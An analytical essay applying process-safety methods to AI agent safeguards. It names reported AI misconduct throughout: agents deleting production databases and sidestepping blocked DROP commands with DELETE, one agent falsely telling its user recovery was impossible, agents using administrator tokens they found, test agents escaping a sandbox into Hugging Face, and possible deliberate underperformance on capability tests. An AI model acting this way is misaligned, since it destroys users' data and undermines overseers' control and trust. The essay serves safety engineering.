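A company that buys an agent also depends on what the developer says about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nine of them had no documented guardrails. Sandboxing or similar isolation was documented for nine agents, limits on what tools may do for eight, and defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) for seven. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously had none.

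These counts reflect what is documented, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents. A developer may have good safeguards that it doesn't describe, or describe safeguards that don't work. The index partly addresses this by distinguishing "None found", where the researchers found no public information, from "None", where they confirmed the absence. An inventory should likewise distinguish a barrier whose owner is unknown from one confirmed to have no owner, so that people know whether to look for the owner or decide what to do without one.

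Buyers would have particular trouble filling in the "last test" column. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results, and only three had documented testing by a third party. The index had no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Buyers may also be unable to read past runs, since 12 of the agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit.

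The index also includes a barrier that is hard to classify as designed or accidental. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly with internal databases and organisational tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as "creating a natural sandbox that limits external impact". HubSpot may have kept the tools narrow for safety, or because business customers wanted those tools first. The limit would weaken as soon as someone connected an agent to a tool that reaches outsiders, and a customer who didn't know why the limit existed might not realise it had weakened.

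### When every part works as intended

ICAO's own guidance describes the bowtie as most valuable for hardware and simple systems with little or no software, whereas an agent deployment is nearly all software. The guidance also says that the method's linear model of accidents is "at odds with current systems thinking".

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson objects that analysts using traditional tools treat an accident as a chain of failures and look for places to break it. Many modern accidents happen even though the parts work as designed. Software in particular usually causes a loss by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

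Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when the liquid they used, ethylbenzene, reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level. To keep liquid out of the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas, an automatic system closed the route to it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor exploded, although no physical safety device had failed before the vessels burst.

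Shell once had good evidence that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Leveson adds that the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, where "special conditions" prevented an explosion. If someone had asked why those incidents did not end in explosions, Moerdijk could have been warned.

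The same kind of accident could happen in the database example. Suppose that when a customer's record disappears from the live database, another program erases it from the backups within a day, because some customers have asked the company to forget them. The agent proposes deleting several hundred duplicate accounts, and an engineer approves. Some of the accounts actually belong to parents and children who share a name and address. The credentials, prompt, classifier and erasure program all work as designed, and the records are permanently lost. Because the engineer approved the deletion, the top event on the bowtie, an unauthorised deletion, never happens.

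Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical instructions. It treats safety as a matter of keeping a system under control, and has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
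3. Work out how each command could be unsafe.
4. Find the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

The handbook defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss "together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions" (quoted in Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). This definition helps separate design from luck, because the analyst can't dismiss a hazard just because conditions are usually favourable.

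In the third step, the analyst considers four ways a command can be unsafe. For "delete account", the agent might fail to delete an account a customer has asked the company to erase. It might delete one that isn't a duplicate. It might delete a duplicate too early, before copying its orders to the remaining account. Or it might stop too soon and leave half the accounts merged. The analyst then does the same for the other commands in the system, including the engineer's "approve" and the backup program's "erase".

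The fourth step often reveals missing or wrong information. In Leveson's model, whoever gives commands acts on a picture of the system's current state, and an accident can follow when that picture is wrong. The agent in Antipov's case mistook the live database for the test one. The approving engineer in the example saw a list of names and could not tell a duplicate account from a relative's. STPA would therefore add items that a search for interruptions could easily miss. The company could display "live" or "test" before every deletion, show the engineer both accounts' birth dates, and make the erasure program wait 30 days unless the customer had asked for the deletion.

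*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted form of STPA to a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. In its example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and each tool works as it should.

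Doshi and colleagues first asked who has a stake in the agent and what each of them values. The user values privacy, for example, so a leak of private information is a loss. They turned the losses into requirements, and the requirements into rules precise enough for software to enforce. One rule is that an email must not contain anything private to someone other than its recipient. Another is that after every change to an event, the agent must email each attendee once. Software outside the agent would check every tool call and block it, require it, allow it or ask the user.

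Doshi and colleagues then modelled the system in Alloy, a language for checking designs by logic. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none up to the fixed length it checked, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence for the design, but they had not yet built the software to enforce it in a real agent. The rules also depend on correct labels, because software can't block private data that somebody has marked as public.

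STPA takes time. In a Google pilot cited by Mylius, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Leveson compares STPA with HAZOP, a widely used study that looks for deviations from normal operation. At a fertiliser plant, an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply during a certain kind of shutdown. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is a single comparison, reported by STPA's leading advocate, but it shows that a long list of actions can omit an important one.

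Defenders of the bowtie have replied by extending it. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) argues that the diagram has stayed popular because it prompts focused discussion, and proposes a version for systems whose causes don't follow a simple line. A presentation on SINTEF's website describes the issue as whether the chain-of-events model gives the most useful explanation of an accident, rather than whether it is right or wrong.

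The inventory is a sensible start for an agent deployment because a small team can finish it in a few days, but Leveson's objection exposes a gap in it. The shutdown system at Moerdijk could have had a complete row in the table, with a clear function, an owner and a recent test, and the row still would not have shown that the system trapped gas whenever it worked. A seventh column could record what else happens when the item works as intended. If an agent can take irreversible actions, that column will probably not be enough, and the company should carry out at least a small STPA on them.

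Mylius suggests that a systematic method would also let language models do more of the analysis. That adds another component that could make mistakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis, counting the on-call engineer among its controllers. It derives 21 principles for what the tool writes and eight for the system around it, each enforced at a specific place in the code.

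## Which safeguards around an agent qualify as designed barriers?

The company in the customer-database example planned four of the ten items in its inventory: the restricted credentials, the approval prompt, the action classifier and the nightly backup. Planning them is enough to meet Sklet's definition of a barrier. To be credited in a LOPA, each must also have all seven attributes of an independent protection layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, validation and audit, access security, and management of change.

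Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, explains the functionality requirement as the ability to work in actual service conditions and in every operating mode where the hazardous event can occur. An approval prompt that works only while an engineer is at the keyboard therefore fails this requirement if the agent also runs unattended at night.

### The bypass is part of the barrier

A barrier's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) insist in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that this figure cover everything that could disable the barrier, including isolation valves and software bypasses. In their experience, this is the hardest rule for new analysts to learn.

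The main example is a relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Many relief valves have a block valve on either side so that workers can isolate them for maintenance. Several companies pooled their data and found that the relief valve failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but that somebody had left a block valve closed between 1% and 4% of the time, even though it carried a tag saying it was sealed open. An industry committee therefore decided to count a relief valve with block valves and ordinary tags as failing one time in ten. A plant can claim a lower failure rate if independent audits show that workers leave a block valve closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs something more dependable than a tag, such as position switches that prevent startup.

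Almost every safeguard around an agent has something like a block valve, usually a setting that someone can change in a few seconds.

### Detect, decide and act

Some barriers work just by being there, like the fence or dike in Wolters Kluwer's example. An active barrier has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. A safeguard missing any of these three functions is only a barrier element.

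Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both a complete barrier and an incomplete one. In its "auto mode", an action classifier replaces most approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks twice when the agent hands part of a job to a second agent. The first check is a complete barrier because it can detect a problem, decide and act by refusing the handover. The second check reviews everything the second agent did, after it finishes. This barrier is incomplete because the classifier only attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem, and the first agent can ignore the warning.

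The three steps also have to finish in time, and Sklet lists response time among the attributes of barrier performance. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a monitor that read the logs an hour later would have been too late to prevent it. An offline monitor that reports after an irreversible action can't count as prevention for that action, but it may still limit later harm, for example by getting somebody to revoke the agent's access before it reaches a second database.

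### Restricted credentials and permissions

A database checks each command an agent sends against a list of commands the agent's account may run, and refuses any that aren't on it. This is close to a passive barrier, because the check is the same for every command and doesn't depend on detecting danger. To stop a given harm, the list must exclude every command that could cause it, and the agent must have no other account to use.

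In August 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) could cite only incident reports, not controlled comparisons, on how well isolation contains agents. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) have since measured the effects of restricted accounts in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They gave small open-weight models ordinary-sounding jobs with a hidden hazard, such as freeing disk space quickly, on nine kinds of database. The agent had the default account from a fresh installation in some trials and a restricted account, based mostly on the vendor's advice, in others.

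With the restricted account, the share of trials that permanently destroyed original records fell from 11.1% to zero on the database Valkey but stayed at 4.9% on PostgreSQL. Nearly all the Valkey losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account could not run. The restricted PostgreSQL account could not use DROP, which removes a table, or TRUNCATE, which empties one. But it could still use DELETE, which most applications need, and a DELETE without a WHERE clause also empties the table. In 6 of 36 trials of the disk-space task on PostgreSQL, the database blocked a DROP or TRUNCATE, and the agent then used DELETE to remove rows from the same table.

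The restricted PostgreSQL account kept agents from dropping a backup copy of the orders table. If the loss of that copy is also counted, the figure fell from 13.7% to 5.1% with the restricted account. The models tested were far weaker than the ones companies use for serious work, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models. The restriction should still work with them, because a database refuses a forbidden command whichever model sends it.

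Credentials most often fail on access security. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, came across it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. The agent at PocketOS also found a credential, an access token on the user's machine, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, the company that hosted the database. The Daily WTF quotes the founder of PocketOS, who had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage volumes. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious.

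Under the boundary rule, every other credential the agent can reach counts as part of the restricted-account barrier. An audit should therefore search the agent's environment for passwords and tokens and try the forbidden command with each one on a disposable copy. A trial deletion that uses only the assigned account, like the March one in the customer-database inventory, leaves the other credentials untested.

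### Sandbox and network isolation

A sandbox blocks an agent's attempts to open files and network connections outside a set boundary. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that, according to Staufer and colleagues, isolates both files and the network for shell commands. A sandbox doesn't protect anything inside its boundary. If the agent's job requires a connection to the live customer database, the sandbox has to allow that connection, and the agent can mistakenly delete data through it.

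Isolation scores well on independence, because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning or on anyone's attention. Its usual weakness is configuration. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Somebody also has to keep track of each exception. In the Claude tests where engineers had left the internet connection live, Claude could reach the internet without defeating the isolation software. An analyst estimating a sandbox's reliability should therefore include the chance that somebody configured it wrongly, which may be much larger than the chance that an agent finds a flaw in it.

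A misconfigured sandbox can also leave an agent without a second safeguard, because some products skip the approval prompt for any command that runs in a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this works only if the sandbox is correctly configured. If it isn't, the agent has an open connection and nobody is reviewing its commands. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several barriers together, so an analyst can't multiply the two failure probabilities to estimate the chance that both fail.

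The harness could address this with a check similar to the position switches on the block valves. Before each run, it could try to open an outside web page and to write a file outside the permitted folder, and block the run if either attempt succeeded. With such a check, and a review whenever somebody adds a tool, a sandbox plausibly has all seven attributes as a barrier against harm to outside systems.

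### Human approval

Before an action, the harness pauses and shows the action to a person in an approval prompt, then runs or discards it depending on their answer. In principle, this process detects, decides and acts, but it stops a harmful action only if the prompt appears and the person is still paying attention and understands what the action would do.

Permission prompts often don't appear. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. If dangerous commands are as common in those sessions as in others, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would fail to stop at least a quarter of them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down, and whose computers held credentials for production databases.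 Two of the agents dropped tables in production. No data was lost because both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and planned to rebuild, but no separate check would have stopped the same command against another table.

When a permission prompt does appear, it often shows only the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed, with some reports evidently involving both. One prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script.

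Anthropic reported in its engineering post that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its August figure was 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with. In screening for a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

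The most direct evidence on permission prompts is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

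The true catch rate may be higher than the measured one, because developers may be more careful with their own code than testers are with somebody else's, and because Anthropic was arguing for replacing the approval prompts. But the rate could be several times higher and still not earn credit. LOPA counts risk reduction in powers of ten, so a barrier must fail no more than one time in ten, and reviewers who caught half the dangerous commands would still fail one time in two.

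Bridges and colleagues require a company to validate and document a human action before counting it as a layer. They find that most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Companies that run agents could borrow the design of Anthropic's experiment and have the harness occasionally show the reviewer a dangerous command that it will never run, then record whether the reviewer rejects it.

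They also allow each work group to count only once in a scenario. Suppose a developer writes the agent's instructions, approves its commands and reads its logs the next morning. That developer may be tired or mistaken about the database at all three points. The analyst should therefore count at most one human layer, and none if the developer's mistake started the scenario.

Human approval is more likely to qualify as a designed barrier when requests for it are rare and specific. For example, a prompt could qualify if it appears twice a month, identifies the live database, shows how many records will be deleted, and goes to someone outside the project.

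### Action classifiers

The classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages so that hostile text can't influence the verdict. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks the action, the harness returns a refusal and the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the run ends if nobody is there.

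The classifier can block only the actions that reach it. In auto mode, file reads and edits to files in the project folder skip the check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Version control is therefore part of the protection, and files that aren't under version control lack it.

Anthropic has published error rates from several tests:

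| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic employees | 10,000 real actions | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 real actions | 17% missed |
| Attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 synthetic actions | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 commands | 11% missed |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Synthetic; size not published | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements |

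The 17% is the most relevant figure for accidents, because only that sample consists of dangerous actions that agents actually attempted. It is also the least certain, since with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, and leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

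In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the classifier's 5.7% miss rate would support a failure probability of 0.1 for a scenario where an agent sends data to outsiders, but its 17% miss rate is too high to support that figure for overeager deletions. An analyst therefore needs a miss rate for the kind of action in the scenario, measured on the version of the classifier that the company is running.

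The experiment with testers also helps show whether human and automatic checks fail independently, because the people and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier missed 116 of them. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught six. A human check on everything the classifier allowed would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. In *AGENTWARD*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that one trick can get past several automatic layers if they use similar detection logic, and they recommend building each layer on a different principle.

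A simpler check blocks commands that match a list of patterns, such as a database update that doesn't specify which rows to change. Kaya and colleagues tested such a list against scripted mistakes. It stopped every mass update, but they had written the list and the mistakes in the same week, and every known way to bypass the list worked. Neither the list nor restricted accounts stopped a cleanup meant for the test data from running on the live data, because the command was an ordinary one run in the wrong place.

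Access security is better here than for approval prompts. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the settings stored with a project can't switch on auto mode or the mode that bypasses prompts, so a stranger's code can't quietly loosen the checks. Management of change is harder, because the vendor controls part of the barrier. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. Customers who had chosen a default kept it. The change probably improved protection for teams that had relied on the old default, but their inventories could still list an approval prompt where a classifier now makes the decision.

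### Offline monitors

An offline monitor takes in the records of a run, usually minutes or hours later, and reports anything suspicious. Somebody then has to read the report and do something about it. Anthropic's safety pipeline works this way. When the company re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that the pipeline had flagged, it found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The review couldn't prevent any of that harm, though it did help Anthropic choose a safer default. (The comparison is suggestive at best, since people may use the two modes for different work.)

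A monitor can be part of a barrier if the harm is still reversible when its report arrives. The database ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, during which one command can restore it. A monitor that reviews the logs once an hour would review only about 13% of deletions in time to restore the tables, even if someone responded instantly. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has kept deleted volumes for 48 hours. A nightly review would leave at least a day to respond, so the monitor, the person on call and the delayed deletion could together qualify as a recovery barrier.

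The monitor also needs trustworthy input, and agents' own summaries are a poor source of it. In at least 20% of the trials where Kaya and colleagues recorded damage, the agent left no usable report of it. They also describe the case of SaaStr's founder in July 2025, whose coding agent deleted a live database and then told him that a rollback was impossible, although the rollback worked. A monitor that reads the database's log would have detected the deletion whatever the agent reported, as long as the agent didn't have permission to edit that log. Replaying recorded incidents can show how often a given monitor would have caught them.

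### Backups and undo

A backup limits harm after the top event by restoring lost data. This works only if the copy survives whatever destroyed the original, somebody notices the loss, and the restored data is complete and arrives soon enough to be useful. A backup can't recall an email or make leaked data secret again, so it provides no protection in those scenarios.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), by Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the deletion of his DataTalks.Club course platform on February 26, 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create everything again.

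Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over the old state file, which listed the real platform, and didn't notice when the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. This "looked logical" to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the servers and the network. A March report by Fortune traces the accident to the same setup mistake on the new computer.

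The recovery plan relied on nightly database snapshots made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform. But the snapshots were not independent of the database and disappeared with it. Grigorev had also never fully tested restoring the platform from a snapshot. He paid for faster support, and AWS found a snapshot that did not appear in his account. The data was back 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

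For Grigorev, that snapshot was an accidental barrier. AWS may well have had a reason to keep it, but he didn't know it existed, so he couldn't have tested it. While he waited, he began to build designed ones. He made copies outside Terraform's control, turned on deletion protection and moved the state file to shared storage. Every night, an automated job now builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. He also stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands.

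PocketOS was similarly lucky. The company kept its backups on the same volume as its data, so the agent deleted both with one command. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway at first indicated that it could not recover anything, but later did. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure, natural disaster or the loss of a data centre. Railway designed those copies for its own emergencies, and they happened to work when a customer's agent deleted data.

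Another Railway customer soon learned that the PocketOS recovery did not mean Railway could reverse every deletion. The post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, by docrocket-mad, describes the accidental deletion of a business's live bookings and financial records. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The reply was that PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway's safeguards covered, whereas this customer had run a command inside a working database. Railway could not undo the command unless the customer had set up backups.

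Tested backups can work very well. Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four databases. Without backups, between 15 and 18 of the mistakes on each database caused permanent loss, but the vendors' documented backup methods recovered every protected record. Conditions were ideal, with a fresh backup and no customers adding data in the meantime. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the database did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created. A restore test should therefore check who has access as well as whether the data came back.

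The live-agent trials also show why a copy shouldn't be stored next to the original. With the standard accounts, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of those only the backup copy of the orders table was lost. Most of the agents that deleted only the copy were following an instruction to remove everything not on a list. Others needed disk space, and the copy was easy to delete.

### A limit on spending

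A safeguard can be a designed barrier against one harm and an accidental barrier against another. Railway's disaster backups were designed to protect against a data centre fire, but they also happened to protect against a customer's agent. Similarly, a finance team sets a spending limit to keep an agent from running up a bill. If the agent starts deleting the wrong records and reaches the limit halfway through, the limit also protects the remaining records, but only by accident.

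Nobody chose the spending limit with deletions in mind, and the point at which it stops the agent is unrelated to them. Suppose the limit is $20 and each step costs 20 cents. The agent gets 100 steps, and a single command at step 12 can empty a database table. If the company switches to a model that costs 5 cents a step, the same limit allows 400 steps.

A limit can make things worse by stopping an agent after it has caused damage but before it reports the damage. Kaya and colleagues stopped each agent after 15 turns, and in 17% of the trials that caused damage, the agent reached the limit before reporting it. A spending limit could have the same effect.

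The company could make this protection deliberate by adding a limit on the harm itself. For example, the harness might count deleted records and suspend the agent's access after 50, whatever the cost so far. Somebody would have to be responsible for that limit, test it with a trial deletion and review any request to raise it. The harness would also need to count the records before a command runs, or one command could delete thousands.

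The verdicts below are for typical deployments. A company that has tested its own safeguards should go by its own results.

| Safeguard | Attributes most often missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | Access security, when stronger credentials are within reach; functionality, when permitted commands can do the same damage | Qualifies for harms that need a forbidden command, if the agent can reach no other credential |
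| Sandbox and network isolation | Integrity, because of configuration mistakes; management of change, when people add tools | Qualifies for harm to systems outside it, if a check confirms the isolation before each run |
| Approval of every command | Reliability, validation and access security | Does not qualify. Rare, specific approvals could, if tests show that reviewers reject dangerous requests |
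| Action classifier | Reliability for overeager actions; independence from similar checks | Qualifies where its measured miss rate for that kind of action is 10% or lower and the action can't skip it |
| Offline monitor | Functionality, because it acts too late | Does not qualify as prevention. Can be part of a recovery barrier if the harm stays reversible for long enough |
| Backup or undo | Independence, when one command or credential reaches both copies; validation, when nobody has tried a full restore | Qualifies as recovery from data loss if the copy is out of the agent's reach and a full restore has worked |
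| Spending limit | Functionality and validation for any harm except cost | Designed barrier against overspending, accidental barrier against everything else |

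## Do an agent's limits and good behaviour count as barriers?

The safeguards in that table all operate outside the model, but people who run agents usually rely on the model itself too. An engineer might say the customer-database agent won't destroy the company's live records because it isn't capable of breaking into the live system, which is a limit nobody planned, or because its developer deliberately trained it not to.

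### "It couldn't do that"

AI developers have a formal version of the first answer, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) named the "inability argument". This is the claim that an AI system is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome, even with every restriction removed. It can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

To make the argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) first lists the ways the system could cause the harm. Testing these directly could be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that any system able to cause the harm could also do. If the harm is breaking into a company's servers, a proxy might be finding weaknesses in a login system. The developers then train the system on the proxy tasks, to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting would miss, and check that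 it still fails. They also have to show that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users, and that the system will stay incapable of the harm for as long as people use it.

An agent's inability to do something works like a conditional modifier. It lowers the chance of harm, just as having few ignition sources lowers the chance of a fire at a plant, but usually nobody installed it and nobody is responsible for maintaining it. Developers are trying to remove it. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) based part of its case on Claude Opus 4's unreliability at complex tasks. In the same report, Anthropic described "very significant efforts" to train the model to be more reliable and said that its unreliability limited how widely the company could use it.

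One possible exception is "unlearning", which Clymer and colleagues discuss. A developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model and keeps checking that the model hasn't reacquired it. The resulting inability could be a designed barrier because it has a purpose, an owner and a test.

An inability argument also doesn't help with harms that take no skill. Any agent that can use a database can empty a table. In the pilot report, Anthropic similarly found strong reassurance against harms that need long, reliable, undetected work, but less against harms that "could result from one-off actions". For the customer-database company, inability matters only if the agent has to find its own way into the live system, and even then it only needs to notice a token in an old script.

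### How long a limit lasts

METR measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, most of them in software. They also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

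At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Suppose a harmful plan would take a skilled person 270 hours, ten times the current horizon. If the trend continues, models will succeed at it half the time in about twelve months. For a plan only four times the current horizon, the wait is about seven months. In general, the time left is 3.6 months for each doubling between the current horizon and the length of the plan.

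Even this is optimistic. An inability argument requires the model to fail nearly every time, so it stops holding well before the model succeeds half the time. A plan that works one time in fifty is still dangerous if a company runs the agent thousands of times.

The figures are uncertain, the horizon more so than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the expiry date about four months earlier or later.

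Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. Naam compared time horizons estimated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. If real horizons are 33 times shorter but grow just as fast, a limit would last about 18 months longer than METR's figures imply. Naam thinks they are growing more slowly, which would add more time. But these figures measure how dependably a model does what people want, and an agent that usually fails at a messy job can still cause harm by failing badly or on the occasions when it succeeds.

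The pilot report shows how quickly such a claim can go out of date. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks needing more than "tens of minutes" of autonomous action. The report also covered Opus 4.1, but it did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released when it finalised the text in October 2025. A year later, with public models completing some 27-hour tasks, it would be hard to make the claim about any leading model. (The comparison is rough, since Anthropic was describing reliable work and METR counts success half the time.)

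### What testing before a release can do

Testing each new model before release can keep an inability argument valid for a while. Testing makes the loss of a limit a revealed failure, which the developer can detect before deployment. Clymer and colleagues also recommend testing easier versions of the dangerous task to see how much margin remains. That margin must last until the next test. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a company tests every six months, horizons grow about threefold between tests, so a twofold margin is too small.

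A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because the model may have the ability without showing it. The testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Anthropic said in the pilot report that it was not highly confident it had brought out Opus 4's full ability on its sabotage tests.

The result also applies only to the model as tested. Clymer and colleagues warn that better software around a model can greatly increase what it can do. Giving an agent a new tool, a longer memory or a team of helper agents may therefore let it do something the developer had correctly shown it could not do, though few companies would think of a new tool as a change to a safety argument.

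Good tests are also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's set. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialist time, which the essay estimates could easily cost more than a million dollars. At METR's doubling rate, models that now complete 27-hour tasks half the time would complete 32-hour tasks at the same rate within weeks.

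A test before release also comes too late if the harm happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents for hacking ability when they escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Developers run tests like this one to find out what a model can do, so they have to assume that a new model can escape until the test shows otherwise, and build the test environment accordingly.

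### "It wouldn't do that"

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on a system's inability to cause harm, but that later ones mostly could not. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that arguments based on outside controls have the same weakness, because they too assume that the system's abilities stay below some threshold. Developers of very capable systems would then have to argue that the system could cause harm but won't, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument.

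Unlike inability, good behaviour is planned. Developers train models to respect limits, and companies write instructions such as "never delete live records" into the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each task. Both measures have a purpose, an owner and some way to test them, so they meet Sklet's definition of a barrier.

They are less likely to be independent, because the model that starts the scenario is often also meant to stop it. On one path in the customer-database example, the agent mistakes the live database for the test copy. An instruction never to delete live records doesn't help, because the same mistake makes the agent believe it is obeying. On the other path, the agent knows that it lacks permission and finds an administrator's token. An instruction to use only the credentials it was given could work there, because the agent can follow it without knowing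 which database it is in.

The best case for treating a model's restraint as a separate barrier is when the failure begins outside the model. If an engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet, the model had no part in that mistake, so its restraint could in principle be independent of it. In the four Claude incidents, however, the prompt also described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic suspects that the models then engaged in "motivated reasoning", interpreting evidence of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing this description. The false description therefore gave the models a reason not to hold back when the open connection made harm possible.

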